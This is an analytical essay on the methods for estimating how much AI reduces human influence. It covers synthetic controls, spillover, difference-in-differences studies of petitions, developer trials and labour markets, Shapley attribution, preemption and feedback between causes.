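In the placebo tests, mathematics ranked first of the 15 sections that the method could match well enough. Ranking first gives a probability of 1 in 15, or about 6.7 per cent, which is the lowest possible with 15 sections but misses the conventional 5 per cent threshold. Leaving out one donor at a time kept the result between 11.3 and 13.4 per cent. Other donor pools and starting years that passed the researchers' test of fit gave 9.6 to 14.9 per cent.

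The estimate is less certain than this range suggests. Nee and colleagues say that the gap between real and synthetic mathematics stayed within 2 per cent from 2022 to 2025, but they had chosen the weights to keep it small in those years. In a fairer test, they treated each year from 2023 to 2025 as if it were 2026 and fitted the weights only to earlier data. The gaps were 1.1 per cent for 2023, 1.9 per cent for 2024 and −6.6 per cent for 2025. The method can therefore be wrong by more than half of 11.9 per cent in a year without a surge.

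The estimate also depends on the choice of donors. With only the six donors from outside physics, it was −3.4, −0.7 or 11.3 per cent, depending on the starting year. Nee and colleagues set these results aside because the six had matched mathematics poorly in the past. The rule is reasonable, and they stated it openly, but it makes the finding depend on physics being the right comparison.

ArXiv also changed its rules just as the surge began. In late 2025 and January 2026, it required more authors to get an established researcher's endorsement before submitting. If this change affected mathematics differently from physics, it is a separate shock. Nee and colleagues list it among the possible causes of the surge, along with more capable AI, growing familiarity with the tools, and new authors.

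They say their synthetic control identifies an anomaly in mathematics but not how much of it AI caused. Physicists and computer scientists use AI too, so the 11.9 per cent measures only how far mathematics moved away from other fields that also use AI. The baseline also already contains the effects of three years of chatbots, because the pre-period runs to the end of 2025.

The study also measures output, not influence, and output can rise whether mathematicians gain influence or lose it. The number of authors with at least five mathematics papers in eight months rose from 1,234 to 2,241. Some of them may now be able to pursue ideas they would once have had to drop, which would be a gain in influence. But if papers arrive faster than anyone can check them, mathematicians as a group may lose control over what their field accepts as true.

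### When the donors use AI too

The arXiv study shows why spillover is a serious problem for a no-AI baseline. Suppose a country's indicator falls from 60 to 50, while the weighted average of its donors, which matched it well before AI, falls from 60 to 54. If AI caused three of the six points the donors lost, they would have fallen only to 57 without AI.

| | Before AI | Now | Now, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
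| Affected country | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| Donors, weighted average | 60 | 54 | 57 |

The synthetic control uses the donors' actual value of 54 as its baseline and reports an AI-attributable loss of 54 − 50 = 4 points. The true loss is 57 − 50 = 7. The method has subtracted the three points that AI took from the donors:

reported loss = true loss − AI's effect on the donors

If AI had harmed the donors more than the country, the method would show AI increasing the country's influence. The method can also overstate a loss. Suppose AI had strengthened workers in the donor countries by two points, perhaps because firms moved jobs there that AI could not yet do. Without AI, the donors would have fallen to 52, so the true loss would be two points, but the method's estimate would still be four.

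A good match in the pre-period cannot reveal this error, because the spillover happens afterwards. Placebo tests do not help much either. If AI reduced human influence by the same amount everywhere, every country would stay close to its synthetic version and no gap would look unusual, however large the loss.

An analyst can still give a range if she has outside evidence of AI's effect on the donors. If AI took between one and four points from them, the true loss in the first example was between five and eight points. In the arXiv study, AI's effect on the donors' output is unknown but unlikely to be zero. If AI raised their 2026 output by 10 per cent, the baseline without AI would be 42,113 divided by 1.1, or about 38,300, and mathematics would be 23 per cent above it instead of 11.9.

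### Indicators that might qualify

These methods need an indicator with many years of frequent, consistent measurements from before AI spread. AI's effect must also be large compared with the indicator's ordinary fluctuations. Few of the proposed indicators of human influence meet both conditions.

Union membership is fairly well suited to this kind of estimate. In the United States, the membership rate fell by an average of a quarter of a percentage point a year from 1983 to 2024, so a projection a few years ahead is believable, and a sudden fall of two points would stand out. But an important court ruling could also cause such a fall, and workers can lose bargaining power long before they leave their unions.

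Labour's share of income has an even longer record, but it swung by several percentage points during the pandemic, just before the pre-AI period would end, and statisticians often revise it. A projection could probably detect an AI effect of five points, but not one of half a point.

The effect of public opinion on policy is harder to project, because Gilens and Page's study provides no trend to extend. There is no earlier data on how often people override an AI's recommendations, because there was nothing to override before the AI was introduced.

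Narrower indicators look more promising. One example is how often people win appeals against welfare benefit decisions, which shows whether they can still get an official mistake corrected. If one regional office lets an AI make the first decision while others keep human officials, the other offices could be donors. They apply the same law in the same economy, so a recession or a reform would affect them all. The analyst would still have to check that the AI had not changed who appeals, and a higher success rate might only mean that the AI makes more mistakes.

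### Whether any country can still be a donor

Probably no set of countries can provide a synthetic control for a whole country without AI. The California study excluded states with large tobacco programmes of their own, and a similar rule for AI would exclude almost every country that resembles the United States or Germany. The countries that use AI least tend to be poor, isolated or at war. Their labour markets and politics have followed different paths, so they are unlikely to match a rich democracy's path before AI except by coincidence.

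AI would affect even a country where nobody used it. The country's exporters would compete with foreign firms that use AI, its call centres might lose foreign customers, and its citizens would read AI-generated posts on international platforms.

A country that uses AI can still be a donor for a more limited question. Two similar countries may both use AI widely, but one may use it much more. Comparing them estimates the effect of the additional use, and the result should be labelled that way rather than as the effect of AI. Some governments may let officials consult AI but forbid it to decide benefit claims or court cases. If they keep these rules for long enough, they could supply a baseline, at least for those decisions, for a world in which AI is only a tool. Staggered releases, in which the same product reaches different places at different times, also allow temporary comparisons.

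A projection needs no donors, so it remains possible when every country uses AI, but it becomes less reliable every year. If the analyst knows the old trend to within 0.1 points a year, a baseline projected from 2022 could be wrong by 0.4 points in 2026 and by 1.8 points in 2040, even if the trend never changed. It also becomes harder to believe, as the projection gets longer, that nothing except AI would have changed the trend.

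## What comparison groups without AI show, and why they are disappearing

No whole country can now stand in for a world without AI, but some smaller groups have gone without a particular AI tool, or used AI less than others, for long enough to study. Researchers usually compare such groups using difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an outcome in a group that got AI and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that did not. The result equals AI's effect if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

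### A petition site in four countries

Change.org hosts petitions that anyone can write, sign and comment on. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada could use it from 2 October, but Australians only from 15 December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues treated this eleven-week gap as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026). They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and checked that the style and success of petitions had followed parallel trends in the four countries before the tool existed.

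To take invented figures, if the median petition had grown by 60 words in the three countries with the tool and by 6 words in Australia, the tool's effect would be the difference, 54 words. The actual estimate was also about 54 words, an increase of 49 per cent on the earlier median of 110 words.

Petitions also became more alike. The researchers used software to turn each text into a list of numbers, then scored the similarity of every pair from the same country and week on a scale from −1 to 1. Access to the tool raised the average score by 0.056, or 23 per cent, from 0.240.

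These changes did not measurably help the petitions succeed. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.51 percentage points, but the fall was not statistically significant (the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3), so the tool could have done some harm or a little good. Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, so poor writing probably does not explain the lack of improvement. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack local knowledge, that readers may suspect AI, or that people may do less to promote a petition they hardly wrote.

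People use petitions to try to influence decisions, so this study comes closer to measuring human influence than most studies of AI's effects. But a comment doesn't show that a decision changed. The study also measured success petition by petition, so it could miss a loss of influence shared by all petitioners. If officials begin to ignore petitions because they all sound the same, even people who write their own will lose influence.

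The comparison isolates one tool, and not AI in general. ChatGPT was available in all four countries, and some Australians presumably used it to write petitions. Whatever chatbots had already done to petitions in every country disappears in the subtraction:

(chatbots + tool) − chatbots = tool

Corpus and colleagues assume that people in both groups used outside chatbots equally, and they found similar levels of AI-written text in Australia and the other countries before the tool arrived. After the launch, though, a Canadian who would have asked ChatGPT for a draft could use the site's tool instead, so her petition would have contained AI text either way. To the extent that people switched like this, the estimate understates the difference between a petition drafted by AI and one that a person writes alone.

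The group without the tool lasted only until December 2023. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could no longer choose to start a petition without AI.

### Developers who would not work without AI

A randomized trial removes the worry that the two groups would have changed differently anyway. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. According to Fortune, the 16 developers expected AI to speed them up. Instead, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

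In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In METR (2026), a post explaining why it would redesign the experiment, it reports these results:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
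| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from slower with AI to faster with it. But both of the later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers now refuse to work without AI. Some would not join the trial because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier.

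The missing tasks make the trial understate how much time AI saves. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would take him 20. Suppose he has one such task and nine others, each of which takes 10 hours without AI and 9 hours with it. All ten would take 110 hours without AI and 83 with it, a saving of about 25 per cent. If he withholds the first task, the trial covers only the other nine, which take 90 hours without AI and 81 with it, a saving of only 10 per cent.

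Developers who refuse to take part also lower the estimated speed-up if they are the ones who gain most from AI. Abandoned tasks may lower it too. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI, and if people mostly give up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may be the most active users of AI.

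A trial of human influence would have the same problem. If researchers asked benefit offices to let officials decide some cases without AI, the offices that had handed over most of their decisions to AI would find this hardest and be most likely to refuse. The trial would then miss the offices that AI had changed the most.

Researchers can avoid the refusals by asking people to imagine working without AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI. METR asked about value because speed can mislead when AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week. If she would never have spent a week on it, the time saved is worth less than a week to her. But a survey has no comparison group, and such judgements can be wrong, as they were in the first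 trial, where developers expected to work faster with AI but worked more slowly.

METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which every developer gets the same fixed task. It could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but METR expects that even more would refuse to take part.

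### More and less exposed workers

Economists who study employment cannot choose which workers are exposed to AI, so many of them compare occupations in which AI could do or assist with much of the work with occupations in which it could do little. The 19 per cent gap among young American workers, described earlier, comes from such a comparison. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month to follow employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

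Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Relative to its starting level, employment is now about 19 per cent lower in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones (89 against 110, if both started at 100). Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so a slump that hit everyone in exposed occupations cannot explain it. Employers hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss them more often.

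Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in other ways. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) proposes that the hidden difference is remote work. People who work from home are harder to supervise and may learn more slowly, which makes beginners a worse investment for employers. Jobs that can be done from home are also largely those that AI can help with. In the paper, the rankings of occupations by exposure to remote work and by exposure to AI had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

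Researchers examined 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predicted a drop of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in high-exposure occupations relative to low-exposure ones. When the researchers put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. The timing also fits this result. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

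Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same correction for remote work to their payroll data and got a different answer. Before the correction, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Correcting with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work reduced the fall only to 15 points. They also found that, in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, employment of young workers grew more slowly where exposure was higher. They think the disagreement probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and defined "junior" partly by the position rather than by age.

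I think remote work could explain part of the decline but not all of it. The payroll gap kept widening until June 2026, long after the move to remote work, though employers may have been slow to learn that training beginners remotely works badly. Education makes a bigger difference. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate from 18 points to 9. But this adjustment may also remove some of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

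Lambert and Schindler report results only on the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they do not claim that AI has had little effect on jobs.

### Danish workers with and without chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked people about their actual use of AI instead of relying on exposure. Their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, links official Danish records of earnings and hours to a survey of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations, including journalists, teachers and software developers. It is the March 2026 version of a study they first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

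Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent if not, but the same people had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Once Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted the earlier difference, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent up to December 2024.

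Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners. But firms could still be hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to replace them soon, whether or not they have adopted it yet.

The records end before much of the recent progress in AI agents, so the result is already old. It is also weak evidence about influence at work, which can change while pay stays the same. Among chatbot users whose employers had not promoted the tools, 8 per cent had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots. Some of the new tasks reported across the whole survey involved checking AI output, and a worker who checks a draft may have more or less say over the result than one who writes it.

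### Effects that everyone shares

These employment studies all measure differences between groups, so, like a synthetic control, they miss any change that affects both groups equally. Economists call this shared change the missing intercept.

The American payroll figures show how much this matters. In November 2022, of every 100 employed workers aged 22 to 25, 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 were in the rest. An 11 per cent fall in the more exposed occupations and a 10 per cent rise in the rest leave about 51 and 47, for a total of 98. The table below shows three possible worlds without AI. In each, both kinds of occupation are assumed to grow at the same rate.

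| Growth without AI in both kinds of occupation | Young workers' employment without AI | Actual | AI-attributable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 10% | 110 | 98 | 12 |
| 15% | 115 | 98 | 17 |

In the first world, AI has not reduced the total number of jobs held by young people, but some who would have become programmers now work in care homes. In the second, AI destroyed jobs only in exposed occupations. In the third, it also destroyed jobs in the less exposed occupations, perhaps because people who could not find office work spent less. The gap between the two kinds of occupation is 19 per cent in every row, so we cannot tell from the gap alone which world we would have had.

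Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the part their comparison misses is small in Denmark. Their best argument is that AI users can hardly affect the pay of non-users, for example by taking their customers, unless the users' own pay or employment changes first, and neither did. Almost all non-users also said that AI had not affected their earnings. The eleven occupations also kept a stable 20 per cent share of all hours and earnings, but this is less helpful evidence, because the share would also stay the same if AI affected the whole economy evenly.

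These arguments are reasonable for pay up to 2024, but weaker for human influence. An employer can gain from AI in a wage negotiation without adopting it, as long as the staff believe the employer could. A voter who never uses a chatbot still lives under laws that officials drafted with one. Even in Denmark, 4 per cent of non-users said chatbots had given them more work. Among teachers who did not use chatbots, the figure was 10 per cent, largely because they had to deal with pupils who did.

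Few Danish workplaces are free of AI. Only about 6 per cent of workers in the survey said that their employer banned chatbots. Among workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots, provide them or train anyone to use them, 41 per cent had still used one at work. As more workers use chatbots, a comparison of users with non-users becomes a comparison of heavy users with light ones.

### What could still be preserved

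Companies and governments could create new comparison groups on purpose. The easiest way is to delay a release in some places, as Change.org did. A company that chose those places at random would not have to assume that Australia resembles Canada. Eleven weeks were enough to see petitions get longer, but officials might take years to change how they respond to petitions, and a delay of years would deprive people of a tool that may be useful. Delaying a more capable general model would help with a broader comparison, because places without it would resemble a world in which AI stopped improving at a recent date. Comparing them with places that have the newer model would show what it adds to the older ones.

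Some sites could also be kept free of AI for longer. The Danish employers who ban chatbots are a poor sample, because bans persist mainly where the data are sensitive or mistakes have serious consequences, as in financial advice and law. A benefits agency could pick five of its fifty offices at random and have staff make every decision there without AI for the next five years. It would have to check that they were not consulting chatbots on their own phones. Claimants would still send in letters written by AI, so the five offices would show what happens when only the officials do without it.

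Dated records cost less than either, and they can be used in any later comparison with the past. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) explains why some of them must be collected soon. The longer a firm uses AI, the harder it becomes for its managers to say what AI changed, because they will also have bought other equipment and reorganized the work. By 2036, a firm's managers may never have known how the work was done before AI, which managers in 2026 may still remember.

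Records are useful only if they stay comparable. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services and began asking about its use in any business function. The share of firms that said yes rose from 10 to 17 per cent, according to Goldschlag. When an agency has to change a question, it can ask similar firms the old and new versions in the same month to measure how much of the rise comes from the wording. Payroll records avoid this problem, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* keeps the series on young workers up to date. Public agencies could start a similar series on how often their officials override an AI.

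### People who used to work without AI

Even if METR paid enough to bring every developer back, their work without AI might not show what programming would be like if AI had never spread, because some have grown used to working with it. One developer compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. In a world without AI, he would have kept working the old way every day.

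The no-AI baseline describes people who never stopped practising. Taking AI away from someone who relies on it measures something else, namely how well she copes with losing it. The two can even point in opposite directions. In an invented example, an official reviews 100 faulty decisions under different conditions:

| Condition | Faulty decisions caught |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 |
| With AI, after three years of using it | 60 |
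| Without AI, on the day she loses it | 55 |

A trial that took AI away for a day would find that she catches 60 errors with AI and 55 without it, a gain of five. But if she would still have caught 80 in a world without AI, then she catches 20 fewer because of AI. The difference of 25 between 80 and 55 is the skill she has lost, which lowers the trial's baseline and makes AI look helpful. The figure of 55 is still useful to an agency considering switching AI off, because it estimates how many errors she would catch on the first day.

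Nobody has shown that the developers in METR's trial lost skills. They told METR that working without AI had become slow and unpleasant, which could be true even if their skills had not declined. Researchers could find out with a longer trial that tests people on the day they give up AI and again after some months of practice without it. If the official recovered from 55 to 78 in that time, only the second result would fairly represent a world without AI.

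An office that has never adopted AI is a better comparison than one that gives it up for a trial, provided it keeps training new staff to work without AI. An official who started work in 2025 may have learned to review decisions using AI from the beginning, so practice during a trial can't restore her ability to review them without it. Each year more of the staff will be like her.

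## Can AI's share of the loss be separated from other causes?

Even a perfect estimate of the world without AI would not settle how much of the loss AI caused. The AI-attributable loss is the difference AI made on top of everything else that was happening. If AI and the other causes worsen each other's effects, part of the loss would not have happened without both, and the AI-attributable loss includes all of that part.

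AI could well speed up the older trends. Programs that read company reports in seconds could enlarge the role of financial trading, translation software could let a firm move customer service abroad, and an agency that drafts rules with AI could issue more of them. The older trends could also speed up AI adoption. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't, and globalization gives most firms more competitors. They also point out that employers must follow rules on wages, safety and social security when they hire people but face few such rules when they use AI. More labour regulation could therefore make AI more attractive.

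Most of this is argument rather than measurement, and some effects may go in the opposite direction. For example, an AI that answers the phone could reduce offshoring by replacing an overseas call centre.

### Two causes that cost more together

In an invented case, human influence would stand at 60 if neither AI nor the background trends had affected it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
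| Without background trends | 60 | 58 |
| With background trends | 54 | 48 |

The background trends alone cost 6 points and AI alone costs 2, but both together cost 12. The remaining 4 points are the interaction, the part of the loss that occurs only when both causes are present:

interaction = 12 − 6 − 2 = 4

The no-AI baseline is 54, so the AI-attributable loss is 54 − 48 = 6 points, which includes the whole interaction. If an analyst instead removed the background trends and kept AI, the baseline would be 58, and the loss attributable to the trends would be 58 − 48 = 10 points. The two results add up to 16, although people have lost only 12 points, because both include the 4-point interaction.

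Total loss still equals background loss plus AI-attributable loss (12 = 6 + 6), but only because background loss is defined as the loss the trends would have caused by themselves. If we started instead with the loss AI would have caused by itself, we could write 12 = 2 + 10, which is just as correct.

Despite the overlap, a government that can address only one cause can compare the two directly. Removing AI would restore up to 6 points, and reversing the trends would restore up to 10, though the government cannot expect 16 points from doing both. The overlap becomes a problem when someone needs shares that add up to the total loss, such as a court dividing damages or a legislature setting a levy on AI companies.

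### Averaging over the order

Lloyd Shapley's *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applying the rule to causes means adding them one at a time in every possible order, recording how much each one adds to the loss, and averaging each cause's amounts across all the orders.

| Order | Added by AI | Added by background trends |
|---|---|---|
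| AI first | 2 | 10 |
| Background trends first | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 8 |

The shares now add up to 12 points. With two causes, the rule always splits the interaction equally, so AI's share is its own 2 points plus half of the 4 points from the interaction.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets all four of the following conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Causes that make the same difference in every combination must get equal shares, and a cause that never makes a difference must get nothing. Finally, if the total is the sum of two separate losses, each cause's share must be the sum of its shares in those losses.

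These conditions give every order equal weight, even though the background trends came first. Negligence law often assigns responsibility differently. Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury. By analogy, AI would be responsible for 6 points. A developer could reply that AI would have caused a loss of only 2 points in a healthier society, and that AI did not make society fragile.

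The rule also requires an estimate of the world with AI but without the background trends, which is even harder to imagine than a world without AI. Today's AI, for example, depends on globalization for its hardware. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) cites Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, who found that AI-related products made up 23 per cent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2023.

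How an analyst groups the causes can also change AI's share. Suppose the background trends are globalization and bureaucratic growth, each causing a loss of 3 points by itself, and the 4 extra points are lost only when both combine with AI. If the analyst counts the trends as two causes instead of one, the rule divides the 4 points three ways instead of two, and AI's share drops from 4 points to about 3.3. Adding financialization as a fourth cause would require values for sixteen worlds, one for each combination of causes, and only the present world exists.

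A monitor would do better to publish the range from 2 to 6 than the single figure of 4. AI reduces human influence by 2 points without the other trends and by 6 with them, but no change anyone could make would produce a difference of 4.

### Explaining the same fall several times

Economists have run into a related problem in explaining the fall in labour's share of income. Grossman and Oberfield (2022) reviewed the research in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, where a search for the relevant words found more than 12,000 works from a single decade. They found that the proposed explanations, added together, easily account for three or four times the actual fall.

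One study attributes 59 per cent of the decline in labour's share of American income since 1980 to an ageing workforce, on the theory that older workers change jobs less and so capture less of what they produce. Another argues that growing concentration, in which a few large firms dominate an industry, can account for most of the decline. Together, these two explanations account for more than the whole decline, even before counting robots, imports from China or weaker unions.

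Grossman and Oberfield think much of the overcounting occurs because researchers study immediate causes that share a deeper one. Better computers may replace some workers directly. They may also help large firms more than small ones, which increases concentration and lets those firms keep more of their revenue as profit. If computers lowered labour's share by 3 points, 2 of them through concentration, a study of computers would correctly find 3 points and a study of concentration would correctly find 2. Adding the two results to get 5 would count the 2 points from concentration twice. Grossman and Oberfield say that technology and market power might well both be responsible for the decline.

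The same chain of causes could lead an analyst to understate AI's effect. For example, AI might lower labour's share by 3 points, 2 of them by making large firms dominant. If the analyst adjusts for concentration as though it were an independent cause, she will attribute only 1 point to AI. A no-AI baseline should use the level of concentration that would have existed without AI, which also has to be estimated.

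Researchers may also have looked mainly for causes that push labour's share down, since they set out to explain a fall. For example, three forces might have changed the share by −8, −7 and +10 points, a net fall of 5 points. If only the two negative effects are published, they add up to a fall of 15 points, three times the actual fall, even though each estimate is accurate. People who study disempowerment could make the same mistake if they record the ways AI reduces human influence but neglect the ways it increases it.

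Comparisons between industries also have the missing intercept problem, so a cause can look important in them without affecting the country as a whole. In *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?* (2018), David Autor and Anna Salomons compared industries whose productivity grew at different rates. They estimated that automation lowered labour's share by about 7 percentage points across 19 countries from 1970 to 2007. Their comparison leaves out technology's effect on the general level of wages. But if technology makes workers more productive everywhere, wages rise everywhere, and in a simple model this returns labour's national share to where it began. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that the industry comparison would still show a slope of about −0.54 in that model. Autor and Salomons found −0.58, so their data are also roughly consistent with automation having no effect on the national share.

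Labour's share of income is one of the best-measured indicators of human influence, yet Grossman and Oberfield conclude that economists "still do not have a firm grip" on why it fell. The data on culture and politics are much worse, so an exact figure for AI's share of a loss in either would be hard to believe.

### What would have replaced the AI boom

An estimate of AI's contribution to American economic growth shows how far a share in the national accounts can differ from a comparison with a world without AI. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025. According to *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025), this investment made up only 4 per cent of GDP but was growing fast while most of the economy hardly grew. Without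 it, growth would have been 0.1 per cent at an annual rate.

That last figure comes from subtracting one category and leaving everything else unchanged. Furman himself warned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other sectors would have grown more, perhaps enough to make up about half of what the boom contributed. The boom supplied 92 of every 100 dollars of growth, but on that very rough guess, other sectors would have supplied 46 of those dollars without it, so the boom's net contribution was only 46 dollars.

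Imports also reduce the figure. When a company buys a foreign server, the national accounts add its price to investment and subtract it as an import, because GDP counts only what a country produces. Futurism quotes Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, making this point, and Gizmodo reports his conclusion that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had put AI-related investment at 39 per cent of growth in the third quarter of that year.

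Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, tried to allow for imports in each quarter. Axios reports their estimate that AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last three months of 2025 and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the next quarter, AI-related spending after imports accounted for 0.73 of the 2.1 points of growth. The official accounts have no category for AI, so Soto and colleagues had to choose which kinds of spending to count. Some of these, such as computers, include ordinary office equipment.

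Subtracting imports corrects the accounts, but it doesn't show what people would otherwise have done with the money, chips and electricity. Measuring lost human influence likewise requires estimating what would have happened without AI. If AI makes 40 per cent of a city's planning decisions, residents have not necessarily lost 40 per cent of their influence over planning, because consultants or distant officials might have made half of those decisions anyway.

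### Losses that would have happened anyway

Sometimes another cause would have produced the whole loss if AI had not. In a hypothetical country, elected local boards allocate school places. In 2026 an AI system takes over these decisions, and people lose 5 points of influence as a result. A central agency had been due to take over the decisions in 2028, but with the AI in place it never needs to.

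By 2029 the boards would have had no power even without AI, so the loss attributable to AI is zero. If we remove the agency's plan and keep the AI, the boards still have no power, so the loss attributable to the plan is also zero. People have lost 5 points, but neither cause accounts for any of them. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect, and it is the standard objection to the counterfactual account of harm.

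Shapley's rule gives each cause 2.5 points. But it would give the same answer if the AI and the agency had taken over the decisions together, so the answer doesn't reflect that only the AI took them over.

Philosophers have proposed several ways out:

- **Keep the counterfactual verdict.** Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual account against common objections. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) presents a paper by Adam Wingårdh, who thinks objections from special cases have limited force. But preemption may not be a special case for human influence. A no-AI baseline deliberately keeps bureaucracy growing, so it will often include an agency that was about to take the same power.
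- **Blame the causes together.** Neil Feit, developing a suggestion by Derek Parfit, holds that several events can jointly harm someone even if none does so alone. Without the AI and the agency's plan, the boards would have kept their 5 points. *Plural harm* argues that Feit's version is fatally flawed. One obvious worry is that it makes the agency part of the harm, although it only had a plan.
- **Compare with doing nothing.** This is Immerman's solution, and it works if the same ministry would have used its own officials had it not bought the AI. If the ministry had done nothing, the boards would have kept their power. It doesn't help if a separate agency was waiting. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that it also fails when someone performs several actions at once.
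- **Ask what actually caused the loss.** On Zhou's causal account, common sense settles this case: the AI took the boards' power.
- **Choose the relevant alternatives.** Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that a situation raises particular questions and that only some alternatives bear on them. Compared with the boards, the AI costs people 5 points, and compared with the agency it costs them nothing.

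A monitor doesn't have to decide which of these theories of harm is correct. If a government is considering a ban on AI, the counterfactual verdict is the right one, because by 2029 a ban would only hand the decisions to the agency. Thieme's approach is also useful because it requires the monitor to specify which alternative it has in mind. To return power to the boards, the government would have to stop both the AI and the agency, so the monitor should also publish their joint effect of 5 points.

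Assigning responsibility requires a record of who made the decisions before, who makes them now, and who approved the change. Such a record is possible for school places, but not for labour's share of income, which no one formally transferred. Publishing results every year would also help. For example, an AI-attributable loss of 5 points in 2026 and 2027 and zero from 2028 would show that AI brought the loss forward by two years.

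### When losses feed each other

AI's share of the loss is hardest to separate from other causes if Kulveit and colleagues are right that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. They give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

They also argue that a remedy in one system can shift the problem to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays the money to people who have lost their jobs, it restores their incomes. But the government no longer depends on their taxes, while they depend on its payments, so they may lose political influence. An indicator of income would improve while an indicator of political influence fell, and it would be unclear whether AI or the remedy caused the political loss.

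Feedback does not by itself make separation impossible. Assume that every point of influence lost directly causes a further half point of loss elsewhere, which causes another quarter, and so on. If *k* is the strength of this feedback, here 0.5, then

total loss = direct loss × (1 + *k* + *k*² + ...) = direct loss ÷ (1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.5, every direct loss doubles, whatever its cause. If the background trends directly cost 3 points and AI directly costs 0.6, their full costs are 6 and 1.2, and the two add up without any interaction.

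But AI might also strengthen the feedback. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could be better than people at finding ways to turn influence in one system into influence in another. If AI raises *k* from 0.5 to 0.7, the result is the invented case from above:

| | Direct loss | Feedback (*k*) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background trends alone | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| AI alone | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 |
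| Both | 3.6 | 0.7 | 12 |

A small error in *k* now has a large effect on the estimated loss. With both causes present, the total loss would be 18 points if *k* were 0.8 and 36 points if it were 0.9.

If the feedback is 1 or above, the loss continues until nothing is left. Suppose the trends and AI each produce a feedback of 0.5 alone and 1 together. The trends alone would remove 6 points, and AI alone would remove 1.2. Together they eventually remove all 60, and 52.8 of those points are due to their interaction. Any division of those 52.8 points between AI and the trends would be a convention, because neither cause would have produced them without the other.

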